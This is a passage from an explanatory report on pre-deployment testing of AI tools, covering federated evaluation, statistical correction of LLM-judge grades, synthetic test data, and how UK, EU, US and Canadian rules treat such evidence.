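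Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare* announced that the products performed consistently well across ethnic groups. The paper supports this for serious disease, but for healthy eyes, the false alarm rate of a single product varied by up to 44 percentage points between groups. The groups were defined by age, sex and deprivation as well as ethnicity, so the largest gap may be unrelated to ethnicity, but a hospital should find out which patients it affects before buying. The study also can't show how products from the 17 companies that didn't take part would have performed.

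### Testing at several sites

A result from North East London may not hold in Cornwall. According to the UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*, each NHS trust has to test a tool from scratch even when another trust has found it effective. The government plans a shared cloud with secure connections to every trust. A cheaper option is a federated test, in which every site runs the same code on its own records and sends only totals to the centre.

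*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of FAMOS, the dashboard that detected rising agreement with AI in Glasgow. Two NHS organisations each ran two commercial chest X-ray products on their own computers and shared only summary results. The study simulated monitoring and didn't measure the products' accuracy. Several of its authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes FAMOS.

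The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that, so they could report on image quality and changes in the AI's outputs for only one of the two sites. Deleting data quickly is good for privacy, but without a central copy, nobody can redo the analysis. The sites should agree beforehand how long to keep the raw results.

They should also agree to return counts. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* compared a federated model with one built on pooled records. Its researchers used the pooled records to calculate what share of cases the model caught, because this requires each patient's outcome and couldn't be calculated directly in the federated setting. Most federated projects have no pooled records, but each site can fix a threshold and return the same four counts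 as Amsterdam did, and the centre can add them up.

Percentages are harder to combine. Suppose 90 of 100 flags are right at one site and 450 of 900 at another. Averaging 90 and 50 percent gives 70 percent, but only 540 of the 1,000 flags, or 54 percent, are right.

None of this needs an expensive platform. In *FedMann*, a study of a blood cancer, researchers coordinated the exchange of models between hospitals by hand. Each site tested its own model and the other site's on patients it had kept out of training, which directly measured how well each model worked at the other hospital.

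### Correcting a machine's grades

Access to real cases doesn't tell testers which of the tool's answers are right. Experts can judge that, but slowly, while an LLM judge can grade thousands of answers and be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Prediction-powered inference uses both. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with machine predictions on a large unlabelled one. In words, the formula is:

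*corrected estimate = machine's score on the large set − (machine's score on the checked cases − experts' score on the checked cases)*

Suppose an automated grader marks 90 percent of a tool's answers correct on 2,000 real cases. On another 100 cases, drawn at random from the same records, the grader marks 91 percent correct and experts mark 84 percent correct. The grader overestimates accuracy by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 7 = 83 percent.

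Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which can be written as:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

Here *p* is the machine's score on the large set of *n* cases, *m* is the number of checked cases, *d* is the share of checked cases on which the machine and the experts disagree, and *b* is the difference between their scores. Suppose the machine passed nine answers that the experts failed, and failed two that the experts passed. Then *d* is 0.11, and the margin of error is about ±6.5 points.

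The experts' 100 grades alone would have given 84 percent, with a margin of about 7 points, so adding 2,000 machine grades improved precision very little in this example. The machine grades alone give 90 percent with a margin of only 1.3 points, which makes the worst of the three estimates appear the most reliable.

How much a machine grader helps depends on how closely its grades follow the experts'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula for the number of expert grades that the combined data are worth:

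$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

*N* is the total number of cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between the machine's grades and the experts'. With 100 expert grades out of 2,000 cases, a *ρ²* of 0.6 makes those 100 grades as informative as about 233, while a *ρ²* of 0.2 makes them as informative as only about 123. Arawjo recommends aiming for a *ρ²* of at least 0.4 and not using the machine's grades if it is below about 0.2. A machine that gives nearly every summary a 9 will probably have too low a *ρ²*.

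Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert grades for each tool under comparison, and never fewer than 15. Testers should choose the cases for expert grading at random and use different cases to adjust the machine grader. Otherwise the grader will look more accurate on the expert-graded cases than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

The correction is necessary even when the grader agrees closely with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader whose agreement with humans would conventionally count as "almost perfect" still led to false findings of a difference about 37 percent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 percent. Even a few mistakes can produce a false difference if most of them favour the same tool, perhaps because that tool writes longer answers.

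*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) is more cautious about complicated corrections. It recommends starting with a simple human sample, organised using the machine's scores, and adding corrections only if the gain justifies the cost. For the 2,000 cases above, experts could grade 90 of the 1,800 answers the machine passed and 10 of the 200 it failed. If they find 81 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 correct, the estimate is again 83 percent, with a margin of about 6 points. An official could follow that sum without a statistician's help.

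Either method also works when the records can't leave the building, because the machine grader can run there, the experts can work there, and the tester needs only the totals.

However, the correction fixes machine grades on real cases and doesn't make synthetic cases more realistic. If the 2,000 applications are synthetic and unrealistically complete, the corrected 83 percent will only describe how the tool does on applications like those, even if experts grade 100 of them perfectly. Combining synthetic cases with a few real ones, as Hoang Thanh and colleagues did, is a different method with its own limits.

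### When no data exist

Suppose a city wants to test a tool that would advise on applications for a new rent grant. It has no records to send a test to, but another city may already run a similar grant. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* similarly suggests that clinics without the resources for a full local test work with institutions that have similar equipment. For a grant, the eligibility rules, the form and the applicants' languages probably matter more than the size of the city. If possible, the city should send its test to two such cities, because a tool that is wrong for 8 percent of applicants in one and 20 percent in the other could easily do even worse in a third.

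The city can also generate synthetic applicants from published totals, but these totals, like the summary figures behind the overdose dashboard, don't show how many applicants belong to more than one group. If 30 percent of applicants are single parents and 40 percent are tenants in social housing, between 0 and 30 percent of all applicants could be both.

The city should therefore test a range of assumptions instead of picking one dataset. Suppose the tool is wrong for half of single parents in social housing and for 5 percent of everyone else. If that group's share of applicants could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5 to 18.5 percent. If the stage gate allows 10 percent, the tool passes only if the group makes up less than about 11 percent of applicants. The city therefore needs to know the group's actual share, which a statistics office may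 be able to supply.

Some conclusions hold across the whole range of base rates. If a tool catches 70 percent of bad applications and clears 70 percent of good ones, it will flag 31 percent of all applications when 2 percent are bad, and 38 percent when 20 percent are bad. A city with only enough staff to investigate one application in ten can reject this tool without knowing the base rate. Arawjo also tested the statistical corrections across a range of conditions, using 2,046 simulated scenarios for each test that combined different biases, amounts of noise and sample sizes.

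Finally, the city can collect a small amount of real data from people who agree to it. It could pay volunteers to fill in the draft form with their own details, and promise that the answers won't affect any benefit they receive. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* shows that a small collection can be used to test many tools. At a hospital in Oulu, Finland, 156 people with diabetes gave written consent, and researchers ran 21 algorithms on photographs of their eyes.

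The first 106 patients were consecutive patients at a mobile screening unit. The researchers then added 50 from the hospital's eye clinic to include more severe disease. This makes it easier to see whether an algorithm catches serious cases, but it also raises the base rate, so a larger share of its flags would be correct than in ordinary screening. The researchers didn't collect demographics, so nobody can use these data to compare results for men and women. The city should ask its volunteers for demographic details from the start. It should also expect people with complicated or embarrassing finances to volunteer less often, though their applications may be the hardest for the tool to assess.

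## What do regulators and governments require before deployment?

A city that has tested its rent-grant tool on volunteers' answers still has to check whether the law requires more. That depends on the country, what the tool does, and sometimes when it launches.

### United Kingdom: law for medical tools, guidance for the rest

An AI tool with a medical purpose counts as a medical device, so its maker must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations don't specify whether or how synthetic data count as evidence, so the maker of a higher-risk device has to convince an approved body, an organisation that certifies devices before sale, to accept them. Makers of most devices in the lowest class declare compliance themselves.

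A tool can also take on unintended medical functions. TORTUS is meant to draft consultation notes, but the MHRA reports signs of content outside that purpose in about 39 percent of real-world notes without active safeguards, and in 20 percent with them. Developers should check for such content in every test, because a note-taking tool that suggests diagnoses may fall under stricter rules.

The fullest British treatment of synthetic evidence is the 2025 report by Reich and colleagues. It came from an expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, and isn't official guidance. Reich and colleagues ask makers which of four levels describes their reliance on synthetic data. The examples below are made up.

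| Level | Role of the synthetic data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplement a large real dataset | A hospital adds rare emergencies to 100,000 real records |
| 2 | Fill gaps in real data, together with expert knowledge or a model of the underlying process | Doctors specify how a rare complication develops |
| 3 | Extend limited real data | A developer turns 200 real patients into 5,000 |
| 4 | Provide most of the evidence, with no further real-world evidence or expert adjustment | A developer tests only on generated patients |

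Reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as the device's risk rises. Reich and colleagues think that in most cases the evidence shouldn't be purely synthetic unless the maker has a very strong justification and sets out the limitations. They don't set a pass mark for any level.

Some datasets are hard to assign to a single level. Synthea generates patients from guidelines and expert estimates, which fits level 2, but it includes no real records, which fits level 4. A maker should therefore describe how it produced the data as well as giving the level number.

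The group also wants makers to put fidelity before privacy when they generate the data. It advises against suppressing or aggregating values or adding differential privacy at that stage, and prefers to protect people by restricting access to the finished dataset. This keeps the unusual patients that testers need, but it stops developers from handing the data to outsiders, which is one of the main attractions of synthetic data. An agency may therefore need a low-fidelity dataset to share with programmers and panel members, and a faithful one that stays in a secure environment and supports the regulatory case.

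The report mainly covers data in tables and excludes images and free text. It would not cover Philips's synthetic radiology reports or the invented notes that developers use to test most LLM tools. Some of its principles may still help, such as keeping test data independent of training data.

Regulators may accept some gaps in the evidence before launch if the maker fills them afterwards, for example by collecting real-world data over the five years before the device needs recertification. This is reasonable for a low-risk tool, but with a high-risk tool it exposes patients to some of the risk of testing.

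### What the Airlock recommended

The Airlock's second phase produced 31 recommendations, all "for consideration" and none binding. Several affect testing before launch:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| MHRA | Explain how makers can show that human oversight is meaningful, and how to tell when it weakens |
| Makers | Design validation studies around real conditions wherever feasible |
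| Makers | Record which groups the data underrepresent and plan how to deal with this after launch |
| Makers | Justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds |
| Approved bodies | Judge whether the test data and setting represent the place where the tool will run |
| Approved bodies | Consider clarifying what evidence is enough when representative data are hard to get |

None of the 31 mentions synthetic data. The last one comes closest, because makers often use synthetic data when representative records are scarce. But participants in a workshop on DeepX AI, the skin-cancer tool, discussed whether synthetic or foreign data could make up for the developers' shortage of UK images of some skin tones. MHRA's report does not settle the question.

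The recommendations also include legal provisions on planned changes that would let a maker agree in advance which updates it may make and what evidence each one needs. The government published draft regulations on this in 2026. They would apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes the lowest class of devices.

An independent evaluation of the Airlock found that participants most consistently asked for clearer guidance. In *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the MHRA announces £1.2 million a year until 2029 for a third phase, partly to turn the findings into such guidance. Until that guidance appears, a maker who wants to rely on synthetic data should ask its approved body early which data the body will accept.

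### Tools outside medicine

A tool that screens benefit claims is subject to data protection and equality law, but not to the device regulations. Advice on staged testing comes mainly from guidance rather than law. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluating government programmes.

The guidance covers each stage of a tool's development, from checks on its safety and function through a small internal trial and a larger pilot to full roll-out. Evaluators report after each trial so that officials can decide whether to continue and what to change before they do. The guidance sets no pass marks and leaves technical tests of the model to other documents.

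Evaluators should consider a randomised trial before any other method. They can randomise who gets the tool, when people get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Randomising encouragement suits a tool that everyone can already access. For example, clinicians at Penda often ignored the first version of AI Consult, so Penda could have given extra training to a randomly chosen half of them and compared the two groups.

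The guidance also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which future users and developers imagine that the tool has failed and propose reasons. This needs no data, so an agency could hold one before generating any synthetic cases. A caseworker might point out, for example, that colleagues write their notes after the applicant has gone home.

### European Union: detailed duties that mostly start later

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

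| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force, including wider permission to use sensitive data to look for bias |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for essential benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
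| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

The provision in the last row gives cities a reason to launch before the rules start. A city that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after the rules start. A city that launches the same tool a month later has to comply at once. The first city also has a reason to avoid a major redesign, even if its tests show that the tool needs one.

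The European Commission's *Article 9* sets a requirement close to a stage gate. Once the rules apply, developers must test a high-risk system before launch, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

However, the Act doesn't supply the numbers, and standards offer little help so far. A developer who follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

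The developer of a benefits tool also assesses its own compliance. Of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. A city that builds its own tool could therefore choose the threshold, run the test and decide whether the tool passed. The example gate for benefit applications is stricter because it requires outside reviewers and a decision-maker from outside the project.

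### When synthetic data must come first

The AI Act lets testers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to find and correct bias only if they can't do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They must record why they needed the information, restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

Until 2026, this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI, such as a tool that scores permit applications. The extension allows these checks but does not require them.

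A tester who wants real data therefore has to explain why synthetic data are inadequate, and can cite the weaknesses that make them poor for fairness tests. For example, a city could take a dataset with a known 20-point gap between two groups, generate a synthetic version and measure the gap again. If the gap shrinks to 5 points, the city has good evidence that its generator can't replace the real records.

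The rules also forbid transferring the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it. An outside auditor would therefore probably have to send code for the city to run and receive totals back, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

### Testing on real people before launch

A regulatory sandbox lets a developer test under an authority's supervision for a limited time, following a plan they have both agreed on. The AI Act also allows tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. The 2026 amendments extended this option to medical devices and some other regulated products.

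These tests need a written plan and, in general, participants' consent. People must agree freely after learning what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 61*. Under *Article 60*, they can also withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Authorities can make unannounced inspections.

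Consent protects people but makes some tests harder to interpret. A live pilot limited to applicants who agree could miss the hardest cases. Consent is also hard to give freely when the organisation asking for it is about to decide on your income. A city should at least promise that refusing won't affect the application, and compare the people who refused with those who agreed, using totals that don't identify anyone.

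### United States and Canada: rules for federal bodies

In the United States, federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal tool that screens benefit claims would usually qualify. The memorandum would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, because a state agency ran it.

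Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, and the tests must reflect the results agencies expect in the real world. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can query the tool and study the answers, or send test cases for the vendor to run. Synthetic cases work for both methods, but an agency that used only synthetic cases would struggle to show that its results reflect real use.

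The memorandum also requires an impact assessment and, where appropriate, feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet them. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt under certain conditions, so the first people a tool affects may have less protection than those affected later.

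Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers even tools that only support an official's decision. A questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels. Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias. Systems above the lowest level also need a review by qualified experts, and the department must publish the review or a plain summary of it before launch.

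The directive doesn't apply to systems in a test environment, so a department can try a tool on synthetic cases without an expert review, but it needs one before using the tool in real decisions. The directive sets no pass mark, so the public may learn of a fault without being able to prevent the launch. Both governments have revised their rules before, so developers should check which version applies on the day of launch.

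### How the four compare

| | Is synthetic evidence accepted? | Must affected people be consulted? | Does a failed test block deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Device law doesn't specify; expert advice is rarely to rely on it alone | No general duty in device law; evaluation guidance recommends work with users | An approved body can refuse a higher-risk device; elsewhere the agency usually decides |
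| EU | Not ruled out; testers must consider it before using sensitive data to look for bias | No general duty in the AI Act; real-world tests before launch need consent | A system that breaks the high-risk rules can't lawfully launch once they apply, but developers set the thresholds |
| US federal agencies | No type of data prescribed; tests must reflect expected real-world results | Yes, where appropriate | Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required practices, unless they have a waiver |
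| Canadian federal departments | No type of data prescribed | Expert review is compulsory above the lowest level; public consultation generally isn't | No fixed pass mark; the highest-impact systems need ministers' approval |

In all four, a missing test is easier to challenge than a bad result. If a developer decides beforehand that a benefits tool may be wrong for up to 20 percent of applicants, then measures an error rate of 15 percent, the tool passes the developer's own test. A court or regulator might still object to the threshold, but probably only after launch.

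The rules on consultation are also weak. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a voluntary checklist, goes further for tools that support public caseworkers. It recommends asking citizens, caseworkers and others what they think of using such a tool at all, which solutions would work without AI, and whether they find the risks acceptable. It also recommends considering their answers when deciding whether to start each new phase. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected on these grounds, but the checklist would not have given it a veto either.

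### Aid-funded tools in countries without such rules

A farming chatbot in a country with no AI law may still have to comply with other laws. Kenya, for instance, has had a data protection act since 2019, and a health study usually needs approval from an ethics committee. But these rules mainly protect personal data and research participants, and may not require anyone to show that the chatbot gives good advice.

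Rules in the donor's country don't automatically apply to tools used abroad. The EU's AI Act mainly covers systems that are supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A European company that supplies a tool only to a Kenyan ministry could fall outside the Act, but a Brussels charity that runs the same tool itself might be covered.

The remaining possible source of a testing requirement is the funder's contract. Some funders already impose general conditions, such as the World Bank's environmental and social standards, which require many borrowers to consult affected people and give them a way to complain. The bank didn't write those standards for testing software. The Center for Global Development's playbook covers AI testing, but it becomes binding only if a funder puts it in the grant agreement.

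A funder could release a grant in stages, paying first for the synthetic tests and the panel, and then for a live pilot only if the tool meets criteria that the funder and developer have agreed on. This gives the developer a strong reason to report a pass, since it could lose the rest of the grant if the tool fails. The funder should therefore pay someone else to run the test that determines whether the pilot is funded, and cover the cost of fixing and retesting the tool after a first failure.

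The contract should also name someone in the country who can halt the pilot. A funder in London or Washington may not hear for weeks that a chatbot is recommending the wrong pesticide dose, but a local agricultural officer could find out the same day.
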